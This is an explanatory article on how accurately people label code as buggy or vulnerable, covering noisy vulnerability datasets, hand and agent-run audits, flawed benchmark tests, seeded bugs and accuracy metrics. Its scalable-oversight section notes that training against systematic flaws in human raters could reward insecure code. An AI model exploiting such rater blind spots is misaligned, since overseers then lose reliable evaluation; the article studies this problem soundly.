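# How reliably people label code as safe or buggy, and what changes as programs grow longer

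## What annotators are asked to decide, and why program length matters

Software companies and researchers often pay people, called annotators, to read code and label it as correct or buggy, or as secure or vulnerable. Other people then rely on these labels, mostly without rereading the code, so it matters how often annotators are right and whether they are as accurate on longer programs.

### One function, two questions

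Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers to write a function in the language Python that takes a file path (a piece of text naming a location on disk) and returns the file at that location. Files outside a folder called "/safedir" had to stay out of reach. One participant accepted a solution from an AI assistant that worked roughly like this:

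```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function correctly opens "/safedir/notes.txt" and refuses "/etc/passwd", where Unix systems list their user accounts. But the path "/safedir/../etc/passwd" also passes the check, because it begins with "/safedir". To the operating system, ".." means the parent folder, so the path leads to "/etc/passwd" and the function opens the account list. MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this flaw path traversal. Its example uses nearly the same check in another language, in a program that deletes the file instead of opening it.

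Other inputs also get through. The path of a neighbouring folder called "/safedir_old" begins with the right letters, and so does the path of a symbolic link, a file inside "/safedir" that points to a file elsewhere. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reuses the task and prints a flawed solution beside a model-written comment that mentions both kinds of input.

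An annotator could be asked whether such a function meets its specification, the statement of what it should do, and whether an attacker can misuse it. An attacker clearly can misuse it, but whether it meets its specification is less clear, because the rule about "/safedir" is part of the specification, and on a strict reading the function breaks it. Perry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the wording made correctness and security hard to separate. They counted a solution as correct if it opens files inside "/safedir", and treated everything to do with preventing access to other files as security. Under these definitions, `open_safe` is correct but insecure, while a function that refused every path would be secure but incorrect.

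Another of their tasks separates working code from secure code more clearly. It asked for two functions, one to encrypt a text with a given key and one to decrypt it. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, can do this for any text, so it meets the specification as written, but it is trivial to break. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), a later study of 44 professional developers, also treats working code and secure code as separate outcomes.

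A bug is a fault that makes a program do something other than its specification requires. A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit to break a security property, such as the property that nobody reads files outside "/safedir". The glossary definition in *Software Vulnerability*, from the US standards institute NIST, is similar and describes a flaw, glitch or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. NIST's *BF Software Security Concepts* describes a vulnerability as a chain of weaknesses that starts with a bug and ends with an exploitable error. In `open_safe` the chain starts where the code checks the path without first working out where the ".." leads, and it ends with the wrong file open. NIST also counts a defect in the specification as a bug, which would cover the weak cipher, since whoever wrote the task forgot to require a strong one. Under the narrower definition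 of a bug at the start of this paragraph, the cipher is a vulnerability but not a bug.

Scorers compare an annotator's label with a reference answer, the label they treat as correct. People often call this ground truth, although it can be wrong. Labeling buggy code as safe is a miss, and labeling safe code as buggy is a false alarm. The two need separate counts because an annotator who always answered "buggy" would never miss a bug, despite mislabeling all the safe code.

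### Proving "buggy" and proving "safe"

The path "/safedir/../etc/passwd" proves that `open_safe` is insecure. Anyone who doubts the label can run the function on that input and watch it open the wrong file, and the label stands however well the function handles other inputs. An annotator who labels a function "safe" has no single observation that proves it, because the label is a claim about every input the function could receive and every line that could run.

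*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. There are exceptions, such as a function whose only input is a single byte, where one can try all 256 possible inputs. He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a closed box. For a program, that means reading the code, which is the annotator's job, so a "safe" label is only as reliable as the annotator's reading.

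Security is even harder to judge, because attackers look for inputs that cause failures. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, since a system without known failures may not have failed yet. Mathematical proof only partly solves this problem, because it relies on assumptions about what attackers can and cannot do. If an attacker does something those assumptions ruled out, the system is broken even though the proof is still valid.

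In practice, people replace "safe" with something they can check, usually a list of attacks that the code must withstand. Herley grants that one can observe whether a system meets a fixed list of goals. But an attacker may think of something the list omits. For example, Perry and colleagues' grading scheme for the "/safedir" task names two routes out of the folder, ".." and symbolic links, and counts a solution that blocks only one of them as partially secure. The neighbouring folder with a similar name is covered only by the general requirement that a secure solution contain no security mistakes, so a rater has to think of it unprompted.

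The two labels therefore differ in how much an outsider can verify. A "buggy" label that comes with a failing input is about as firm as a label can be. Without such an input, it is an opinion that may rest on a misreading of the code. A "safe" label usually means that somebody looked and found nothing, either because the code is fine or because they stopped too early. The label doesn't distinguish the two cases, so missed bugs tend to stay hidden.

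### Who relies on the labels

Vulnerability datasets contain functions labeled "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", which are used to train and test automatic detectors. Wrong labels in the training data can teach a detector to make mistakes, and if the test labels contain the same kind of error, those mistakes will be scored as correct. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems on which people compare AI systems, need a reference answer for every problem, and an error in one shifts the score of every system tested.

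Software teams label code as part of their ordinary work, through code review. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) describes this as the manual inspection of source code by developers other than its author. Reviewers now mostly work in software tools, on their own schedules, and take one proposed set of changes (a pull request) at a time. They label each change by accepting it or sending it back, and a bug they miss may ship with the product.

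Companies that build language models also use human judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or rank several of a model's answers to the same request. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. The reward model can average out some of the raters' occasional, random mistakes in passing bad code, but if they regularly pass code like `open_safe`, the training rewards code like it. McAleese and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI with the kind of contractors that rate answers for ChatGPT, warn that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce dangerous behaviour.

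### Four ways length could lower accuracy

McAleese and colleagues list as a limitation that the code in their evaluations was typically quite short. Programs in everyday use can be hundreds of times longer. Dijkstra argued that things which differ by a factor of a hundred or more are incomparable, and that it is a serious mistake to treat such a gap as a difference of degree. One of his examples was finding the owner of a given number in a telephone directory sorted by name. In a small village, a person can do this by scanning a few columns, but in a large city it becomes a major data-processing task.

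That is an argument by analogy, and it doesn't specify what would go wrong for a person reading code. There are at least four hypotheses, and each could turn out to be false or describe an effect too small to matter.

Longer programs may be harder to label reliably simply because annotators have less time for each line. An annotator with an hour to spend can give two minutes to each line of a 30-line function, but little more than a second to each line of a 3,000-line program. Paying a flat fee per item would also encourage annotators to spend less time per line on longer programs. If time were the only problem, a larger budget would fix it.

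Limited memory would be harder to fix. To follow code, a reader has to keep track of what each variable holds and consider two cases at every condition. Dijkstra does this for a fragment of two statements, where a single condition gives him two cases. Ten independent conditions in a row allow up to 1,024 combinations. Readers don't check these one at a time. They use abstraction, and once they are convinced that a function works as described, they stop thinking about the code inside it. So if memory is the main limit, a tidy long program may be easier to judge than a tangled short one, and the number of lines would be a rather poor measure of difficulty.

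Some faults have no single location. For example, MITRE advises programmers to decode input before they validate it. Web software can write the ".." in a file path as "%2e%2e". Suppose one file of a program rejects every path containing "..", and another file, a thousand lines away, decodes the path and opens it. Each piece looks reasonable by itself, but together they let the coded path through. Developers told Braz and Bacchelli that they find it hard to identify such interactions during review, and that they often don't have the code of outside libraries in front of them. These reports describe what developers find difficult, but they don't measure accuracy. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs that spread over many lines. The hypothesis is also more about the distance between the parts of a bug than about program length, since a long program can contain a bug that sits in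 one line.

Lack of time, overloaded memory and scattered faults would mainly cause annotators to miss bugs. But a longer program also gives them more chances to flag harmless code, and one false alarm is enough to get the whole program labelled "buggy". Suppose an annotator wrongly flags one sound function in fifty. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound program of fifty functions is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

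In a program that does contain a bug, the same mistake produces the right label for the wrong reason. Long programs are more likely to contain a bug somewhere. If each of N components is correct with probability p, Dijkstra puts the chance that the whole program is correct at something like p^N. If p is 0.99 and there are a hundred components, that chance is about 37 per cent. Annotators who record only a one-word label could therefore score well on long programs while finding very few bugs.

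Greater length may also help annotators. The symbolic-link attack on `open_safe` works only if a link leading out of "/safedir" already exists or the attacker can create one. Annotators can't tell whether either is true from the function's four lines, but they might be able to from the rest of the program.

### Scalable oversight

AI researchers call the same difficulty scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. For code, the term covers methods meant to let people correctly judge a program that is too long or too hard for them to judge unaided.

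Several of the proposals reduce what a person has to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the basic scheme as splitting a task that is hard to supervise into easier subtasks, having people check those, and using their judgements to supervise the main task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says that iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, both proposed in 2018, follow this pattern. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that in debate, where AI systems argue for and against a claim, the person assesses the arguments instead of the underlying task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls it unclear whether such proposals work for hard research tasks, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

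Any scheme that splits the code depends on how well people judge short pieces, because their mistakes carry over to the answer for the whole. If annotators overlook the flaw in `open_safe` when they see it alone, cutting a large program into four-line functions will not make them notice it. A confirmed fault in one piece usually makes the whole program unsafe, unless the surrounding code keeps the harmful input away from it. But pieces that are each fairly labelled safe can still form an unsafe program. In the decoding example, an annotator could fairly pass each of the two files, and the program would still hand over the account list.

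## Defining the label and establishing the right answer

As the decoding example shows, the right label can depend on how much of the program the annotator sees. It also depends on exactly what the question asks. People collecting labels have to settle both before there is a right answer to score annotators against.

### The unit and the code around it

A label can apply to a line, a function, a file, a proposed change or a whole program. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection. In 88 per cent of them, the task was to decide whether a single function, shown by itself, contains a vulnerability. Only ten covered files, changes or whole programs.

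Labeling small units of code is useful because a developer who knows which line is wrong can start repairing it, but small units leave out evidence. Le (2024), in *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models*, preferred to label files, partly because a single function or statement may not contain enough to explain why it is vulnerable. A fault can also involve more than one unit. Risse and colleagues cite a study in which, for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities, developers repaired one function but the failure occurred in another. Either function could reasonably be labeled vulnerable, so labeling requires a written rule for choosing between them.

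One function in the DiverseVul dataset comes from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, and splits a block of data into equal parts. Shortened and put into Python, its core looks like this:

```python
def slice_size(input_size, num_splits):
    if input_size % num_splits != 0:
        return None    # not an even split
    return input_size // num_splits
```

If `num_splits` is zero, the function divides by zero, so an attacker who can choose that number can crash the program. But the crash can't happen if all the code that calls the function rejects zero first. Risse and colleagues call such a vulnerability context-dependent, meaning that confirming it or ruling it out requires reading code outside the function.

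To find out how common this is, they drew 100 functions at random from those labelled vulnerable in each of three datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, which consist mainly of C code from open-source projects. Two security researchers independently read each function, the developers' repair and any public vulnerability report, and had 15 minutes to decide whether the function was the source of the vulnerability. They agreed on 82 per cent of the functions, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.64, and settled the rest by discussion. The work took more than 150 hours. Only 39 of the functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul turned out to be vulnerable.

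The researchers then found that, for all of those 151 functions, the function's own code was not enough to identify the vulnerability. Roughly half of the cases depended on what some other function does, most of the others on the arguments that callers pass in, and a few on global variables, type declarations or the machine running the program. The researchers also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a surrounding program in which each one would cause a vulnerability, and they succeeded for 82.

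The invented programs are the weaker half of the evidence because many C functions will crash if a caller passes them an invalid memory address, and whether such a caller is realistic is a matter of judgement. The two labellers also co-authored a paper that started from the hypothesis of context dependence. Still, 151 out of 151 leaves little doubt about C functions of this kind, though other languages may differ, according to the paper. Reading one function is still useful, since a careful reader of `slice_size` can see that zero would crash it. But the reader can't tell whether the function ever receives zero, so a yes-or-no label forces a guess.

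Guesses can still score well. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, discarding the structure of the code. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of vulnerable functions found, with 1 being perfect. The classifier scored 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published detector scored 0.96. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best detector, so this shortcut doesn't work on every dataset. Where it does work, a high score against the dataset's labels doesn't show that a person or machine has found the faults.

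One remedy is to keep the function as the unit but show the annotator the whole program. If the program is long, the annotator must then read all of it to produce one label. A slice takes less reading because it contains only the statements, from any function, that affect one particular computation. But someone must first choose the suspicious statement to build the slice around, and that is already part of the search for the bug.

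### The question, and whether "cannot tell" is an answer

The wording of the question can also make it possible to decide on a label. `slice_size` is vulnerable if annotators are told to "assume that an attacker controls every argument", but safe if they are told to "assume that callers pass a positive number", which programmers call a precondition. `open_safe` is easier to label because its specification says which files it must block access to, and an annotator who has the specification can find the fault in four lines.

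Annotators could also state the condition under which a function is vulnerable. For example, they could write "vulnerable if `num_splits` can be zero", which the function's own code supports, and a second person with access to the callers could check whether the condition holds. Risse and colleagues propose that automatic detectors do something similar by generating an example program in which the function is vulnerable, which can then be compared with the real program.

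When auditors leave such rules unstated or choose different ones, they get very different results from the same data. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign and judged 80 per cent of the labels correct. Risse and colleagues judged 47 per cent of 100 labels correct, and Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 24 per cent of 50. The sampling error for samples of this size is roughly ten percentage points either way, too little to explain the gaps.

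Croft and colleagues asked whether the code was relevant to the reported vulnerability, without checking that anyone could exploit it, and they counted unclear cases as correct. Where a repair could have gone into either a function or its callers, Risse and colleagues labelled only the function itself vulnerable, not its callers. Ding and colleagues did not label a function vulnerable if the vulnerability was spread over several functions. They also found that many of the changes behind the Devign labels were unrelated to security. Risse and colleagues suggest that the gap in results also arose because Croft and colleagues had checked "safe" labels as well. But Croft and colleagues report sampling only functions labelled vulnerable, so the difference in rules probably explains more of the gap.

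The teams also handled doubt differently. Risse and colleagues recorded "no decision" only when both labellers were still undecided after 15 minutes, which happened for at most three functions per dataset. If either labeller had an answer, discussion always ended in a label. When any of Ding and colleagues' three annotators was unsure, a security expert led a discussion and then the group voted. Both procedures keep the dataset nearly complete, but the final label does not show whether the labellers agreed immediately or one persuaded another.

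Letting annotators abstain freely has the opposite problem. They tend to skip the hard items, so their accuracy on the rest looks better than it would on the whole set. Anyone who allows "cannot tell" should therefore report how often annotators used it. For single functions without context, that might be the honest answer nearly every time. Risse and colleagues point out that a detector allowed to abstain could catch only context-independent vulnerabilities, and they had found none.

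### Labels inherited from security fixes

Most large vulnerability datasets take their labels from past repairs. When developers change a program, they save the edits as a commit, with a short message describing them. Dataset builders search for commits that fixed a vulnerability and label as vulnerable the earlier version of every function the commit changed. They label the repaired versions, and the functions the commit didn't change, as not vulnerable. This takes little enough work that the datasets can be very large. BigVul, for example, has nearly 190,000 functions.

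The method assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions. Suppose a function copies text into a buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory, but isn't given the buffer's size. A developer fixes it by adding the size as an argument. Every caller must now supply the size, so the same commit edits all the callers, and the method labels them all "vulnerable" although only the copying function had the fault.

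Risse and colleagues traced 48 per cent of the false labels in BigVul and 66 per cent of those in DiverseVul to knock-on changes of this kind. Other false labels came from edits unrelated to the fix, such as tidied spacing or new comments. In Devign, the largest cause was commits selected by mistake, which accounted for 54 per cent of the false labels. Its builders had searched commit messages for security-related words and paid people to check the commits, but Ding and colleagues describe those checks as highly inaccurate.

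Ding and colleagues compared the label accuracy of several datasets, auditing some themselves and using earlier figures by Chen and colleagues for others. Among the datasets with purely automatic labels, the share of "vulnerable" labels that were correct ranged from 25 per cent in BigVul to 60 per cent in DiverseVul. In SVEN, whose builders checked every function by hand, 94 per cent were correct, but the dataset contains only about 1,600 functions.

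They then built a dataset, PrimeVul, with two stricter rules. The first labels a function vulnerable if it is the only function that a security commit changed. The second uses the US National Vulnerability Database, and labels a function vulnerable if the database's description names the function, or names its file and the commit changed nothing else in that file. In the same kind of audit, 86 per cent of the labels from the first rule were correct, as were 92 per cent from the second. The rules yielded 6,968 vulnerable functions, but they discard most repairs that changed several functions at once, so PrimeVul probably contains few of the scattered faults that matter most in long programs.

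All these percentages concern "vulnerable" labels. The "safe" labels rest only on the absence of a known fix, and Croft and colleagues did not audit them because no available method could reliably show that code is secure. Contradictions within the datasets suggest that some "safe" labels are wrong. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul and found that about a tenth of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appear with a non-vulnerable label. Croft and colleagues found one way this happens in BigVul. The dataset labels a function safe when a commit does not change it, and developers later discover a vulnerability in that function.

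### Warnings from static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it and warns about possible faults. D2A, a dataset of about 1.3 million functions from six projects, used one to find unannounced security fixes. It selected commits whose messages suggested a fix and ran the analyser on the code before and after each one. If a warning disappeared, D2A counted the commit as a vulnerability fix.

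Croft and colleagues judged only 29 per cent of D2A's "vulnerable" labels correct, the lowest figure in their audit. More than 97 per cent of the warnings were in the analyser's lowest reliability class. The search of commit messages also produced errors, because a word such as "memory" often appears in messages about changes unrelated to security.

Le examined the commits that D2A had flagged in two of the projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the video library FFmpeg. Only 33 of these 1,585 commits matched a fix that people had recorded. Part of this mismatch arose because D2A had flagged repairs to real vulnerabilities that developers had never reported. From each project, Le sampled 68 flagged commits that official records did not list, and found that 22 in OpenSSL and 43 in FFmpeg were real security fixes. Many of the others reorganised code, added features or reversed earlier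 changes.

Labels this noisy can still help train a detector. When Le added D2A's labels to human ones, detectors found an average of 71 per cent of vulnerable OpenSSL files, up from 37 per cent, although more of their alarms were false. But Le kept D2A's labels out of the test data because nobody had checked them.

An analyser can process a whole project and trace a suspected fault from one function to another, so in principle it can handle long programs, but the analysis takes considerable computing time. Le reports that D2A's builders estimated that analysing one version of a program might take 12 hours or more, and the method must analyse two versions for every commit.

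### Audits by hand

Croft and colleagues audited real-world datasets and found that 20 to 71 per cent of "vulnerable" labels were wrong, a range that is now widely quoted. Devign had the lowest error rate and D2A the highest, with BigVul at 46 per cent. The auditors calculated these rates by treating their own labels as correct, but auditors make mistakes too.

Croft and colleagues' two raters reached a kappa of 0.63, close to the 0.64 of Risse and colleagues' pair. The two expert teams also happened to label the same 70 BigVul functions, so Zhang and Chen could compare their labels. The teams agreed on 77 per cent of the functions, for a kappa of 0.55. With so few functions, this kappa isn't clearly lower than those within each team. Some of the disagreements between the teams must come from their different rules, but the comparison can't separate these from plain errors.

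The auditors also had an easier task than most annotators. They could see the repair, so they knew roughly what kind of fault to look for and where. Annotators of new code have no repair to consult, and a second expert's label is only another opinion. A hand audit is therefore most useful as a reference for old code with a documented history, and much less useful for new code, whose safety people are usually trying to judge.

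Checking files by hand is also slow. Le and a co-author spent 90 hours, or nearly half an hour per file, checking 195 files from commits that had changed several files at once, and they had the commits to refer to.

### Running the code

An input that triggers the fault would settle many of these disagreements, but such inputs are scarce. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) report that nearly 79 per cent of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have no published demonstration. For one benchmark, researchers worked through 448 catalogued vulnerabilities and kept just 23 with exploits that ran.

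Zhang and Chen automated the search for such inputs, using an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to check all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. One of their examples is a commit to zstd, a compression library from Facebook. The commit changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable.

The agent first rebuilds the program as it was just before the fix, with the libraries and compiler it needs. It then reads the fix and writes down a suspected cause and a plan for triggering the bug. For zstd, the suspected cause was that one function stores a byte in the output buffer before checking for room.

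Next, the agent runs attacks and revises them based on the results. Its first attempt on zstd produced a memory error, but the error was in the agent's own test program, and none of the library's code had run. It eventually built an input that leaves no room in the buffer when the suspect line runs.

The agent then runs the versions from before and after the fix on the same input. The old zstd wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned an error message. Without a memory checker, the old version would have run with no crash or error. Finally, the agent saves the code, inputs and logs, repeats the experiment in a clean environment and assigns an outcome. It confirmed the label of the function that wrote the byte and rejected the labels of the other three functions, which ran without a fault in both versions.

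Across the three datasets, the audit confirmed 57.2 per cent of the labels and corrected 19.0 per cent to "not vulnerable". Another 22.3 per cent stayed undecided after an attack, and the agent never got a usable run for the remaining 1.5 per cent. PrimeVul had the highest share of confirmed labels, at 92 per cent, which supports Ding and colleagues' stricter rules. The agent corrected 43 per cent of the labels in BigVul and left 32 per cent undecided in DiverseVul.

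The undecided group is large because a failed attack is weak evidence that code is safe. The input may never have reached the faulty line, the search may have stopped too early, or the tools may have been unable to detect the fault when it occurred. In one BigVul case, the dataset contained only 23 lines of a 129-line function. Those lines ran cleanly, but the invalid memory access was in the missing part. In two others, the attack entered the labelled function but never executed the branch that the fix had changed.

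Zhang and Chen therefore set seven conditions for correcting a label. The run must have a complete record, with evidence that both the labelled function and the disputed line or branch executed. The input must target the suspected fault, and the detection tool must be able to detect it. The agent must document what it tried and why it stopped, and compare the dataset's code with the complete original function. It must also explain from the source code why the attack failed, for example by pointing to an existing check that handles the input. Meeting all seven conditions shows only that the function withstood one kind of attack under the tested conditions. Zhang and Chen accept that undetected defects may remain, a limit Dijkstra described for testing in general.

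Two of the authors reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without knowing what it had decided. They supported 90 to 92 per cent of its confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 93 to 99 per cent of its corrections. But they worked from the inputs and logs that the agent had collected, and a log that ends in a memory error largely reveals the verdict. They had also helped write the criteria. The review is therefore good evidence that the agent followed its rules, but weaker evidence that an independent investigation would reach the same labels.

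The agent did less well when compared with older audits. On BigVul, it agreed with Risse and colleagues on 77 per cent of the functions on which both reached a verdict (kappa 0.55), the same level of agreement as between the two human teams. It agreed with Croft and colleagues on 68 per cent (kappa 0.36). In most of its disagreements with Risse and colleagues, the agent confirmed a defect in a function they had called secure. They had asked whether the function caused the vulnerability that the commit fixed. The agent confirmed any real defect it could trace to the function, even if the public report described a different defect or no attacker could reach the one it found.

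Zhang and Chen rescored LineVul, a detector trained on the original BigVul labels, without retraining it. The share of its alarms that counted as correct fell from 91 per cent under the original labels to 47 per cent under the corrected ones. The corrected test set also left out the undecided functions, so the two tests don't cover exactly the same code.

The whole audit cost about 60,000 US dollars, or less than two dollars per label, and the agent spent about 20 minutes on each. This is far cheaper than using two experts, but the agent still relied on an existing fix to know where to look.

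### Test suites

VulValidate used memory checkers and similar tools to detect failures. For ordinary bugs, somebody usually has to write down what the program should do on particular inputs. A test suite is a set of these inputs and their expected results, and many coding benchmarks label a program correct if it passes every test. These labels can be wrong, because faulty programs can pass weak tests and correct programs can fail tests that require something the task never mentioned.

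In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, an AI model must fix a real problem reported to a software project, and its change counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems, in August 2024 to repair flaws in the original set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had material flaws. In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too strict, for instance because they required a function name that the task never gave. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked features that the task did not describe.

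These shares apply only to the problems OpenAI audited, although The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the 59.4 per cent as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are likely to turn up among such problems. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 if all the others are sound. The selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding tests that are too weak, since a problem whose tests accept faulty programs would look easy and be left out of the sample.

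In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that researchers switch to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit examined the 731 public tasks, using a pipeline that reviewed models' attempts, task information and traces of failed tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. Developers write tests for their own version of a change, so a different version that does the same job can fail them.

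OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. But anyone can easily check for the kind of error it describes by comparing a test with the task description. People who collect labels can't treat a failed test as proof of a bug until somebody has confirmed that the specification requires the behavior being tested.

Tests can run on programs of any length, but a longer program has more behaviour to cover. A test suite large enough to exercise most of a 30-line function may cover only a small part of a 30,000-line program, so passing every test is weaker evidence that the longer program has no bugs.

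### Seeded bugs

All the sources so far involve checking existing code for faults. With seeding, someone inserts a fault on purpose and records where it is, so the reference answer is known before any annotator sees the code. That person can also supply an input that triggers the fault. McAleese and colleagues, for example, used inserted bugs in part of their evaluation.

The Juliet test suite consists of small artificial programs generated to demonstrate particular weaknesses, so whoever generated them knew which ones were vulnerable. Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels in their sample of 70. But about 84 per cent of Juliet's functions are near-copies of others in the set, and a quarter have an exact duplicate with the opposite label. Some of those duplicates are helper functions that do harm only when they receive particular values, so their labels became ambiguous once researchers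 split the programs into functions.

The main weakness of inserted bugs is their lack of realism. Nong and colleagues cite research in which artificial vulnerabilities were easier to detect than real ones, and in which detectors ranked differently from one test suite to another. That research concerned automatic tools, but human annotators could show the same pattern, because an inserted bug may look out of place in otherwise consistent code. Undoing an old fix can reduce the problem by restoring a real bug to its original place, but an annotator who remembers the fix, or can look it up, would have an unfair advantage.

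Seeding also doesn't establish whether the rest of the program is correct. An annotator may report a real bug that nobody planted, and a scorer who relies only on the list of seeded bugs will record a false alarm. This matters more as programs grow, because a long program probably has bugs of its own. Seeded bugs are therefore good for measuring how often annotators miss a known fault, but to measure false alarms, somebody has to investigate each unexpected report, ideally by trying to trigger the reported bug.

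Researchers who insert bugs into a program know where those bugs are, so they can count the misses however long the program is. Zhang and Chen mention a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which automated systems found 54 inserted vulnerabilities in programs totalling 54 million lines. Researchers can also insert the same bug into a short program and a long one, or put its two halves in different files.

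### How the sources compare

| Source of the reference answer | Typical error | Cost | Does it still work for long programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-fix commits | Harmless functions inherit the label "vulnerable"; unknown faults pass as safe. Audits of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul put wrong "vulnerable" labels at anything from 20 to 76 per cent | Very low per label | Partly. The fix points to the fault, but fixes that touch many functions produce many false labels |
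| Static-analysis warnings | False alarms; Croft and colleagues judged 71 per cent of D2A's "vulnerable" labels wrong | Little labour, but possibly 12 hours or more of computing per program version | Yes, as a source of suspects that somebody still has to check |
| Audits by hand | Different rules and honest mistakes; two expert teams disagreed on 23 per cent of the same functions | Up to 15 minutes per function and reader in Risse and colleagues' audit, more for files | Poorly, unless a known fix tells the auditor where to look |
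| Running an attack on the code | Few false "vulnerable" labels, but many undecided cases; a failed attack doesn't prove safety | Under two dollars per label with an AI agent and a known fix | Yes for proving a fault; a failed search means less as the program grows |
| Test suites | Strict tests reject correct programs; weak tests pass faulty ones | Cheap to run, expensive to write and check | Partly. The tests still run, but tend to cover a smaller share of the behaviour |
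| Seeded bugs | Inserted bugs may be easier to spot than real ones; real bugs that nobody planted count as false alarms | Skilled labour for each bug, less if software generates them | Yes for counting misses; no for showing that the rest of the program is sound |

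## Measuring annotator error and agreement

When every program in a set has a reference answer, researchers can score an annotator mostly by counting correct and incorrect labels. These counts are easy to misread when safe programs far outnumber buggy ones. When there are no reference answers, researchers often measure agreement between annotators instead, which can be high even when the labels are poor.

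### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 programs, 100 of them buggy, with these results:

| | Labelled "buggy" | Labelled "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs | 70 | 30 (misses) | 100 |
| Sound programs | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of programs that are buggy, here 10 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of buggy programs that the annotator labels buggy, here 70 per cent. Specificity is the share of sound programs that the annotator labels safe, here 810 out of 900, or 90 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 88 per cent. An annotator who labelled all 1,000 programs safe would have an accuracy of 90 per cent.

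The reason is that accuracy is an average weighted by prevalence:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With nine sound programs for every buggy one, specificity counts nine times as much as sensitivity towards overall accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it weights them equally. It is 80 per cent for the annotator and 50 per cent for the person who never looked at the programs.

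Precision is the share of "buggy" labels that are right. Only 70 of the annotator's 160 flags are, or 44 per cent. In general:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

If half the programs were buggy, the same annotator's precision would be 87.5 per cent, and if one in a hundred were, it would be under 7 per cent. A test set with equal numbers of buggy and sound programs therefore overstates how far a flag can be trusted on ordinary code. "Safe" labels, by contrast, look more reliable when bugs are rare. Of the 840 programs that the annotator passed, 30 are buggy, or 3.6 per cent, but only 10 per cent of all the programs were buggy in the first place.

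Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence, as long as annotators read the same way whatever the mix of buggy and safe programs, so they are the measures to use when applying results from one set of programs to another. Measuring them requires enough buggy programs for sensitivity and enough safe ones for specificity. For a sensitivity s measured on n buggy programs, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). With 100 buggy programs and a sensitivity of 70 per cent, the margin is nine percentage points either way. A random sample of 1,000 programs at 1 per cent prevalence contains only about ten buggy ones, which increases the margin to 28 points. This is one practical reason for seeding bugs.

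### Cohen's kappa

The correction for chance in Cohen's kappa matters most when both annotators answer "safe" most of the time. Let P_o be the share of programs on which they give the same label, and P_e the share on which they would do so if each kept the same overall rate of flags but handed them out at random. Then 1 − P_e is the most that two people could achieve beyond chance, and kappa is the fraction of it that they did achieve:

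kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

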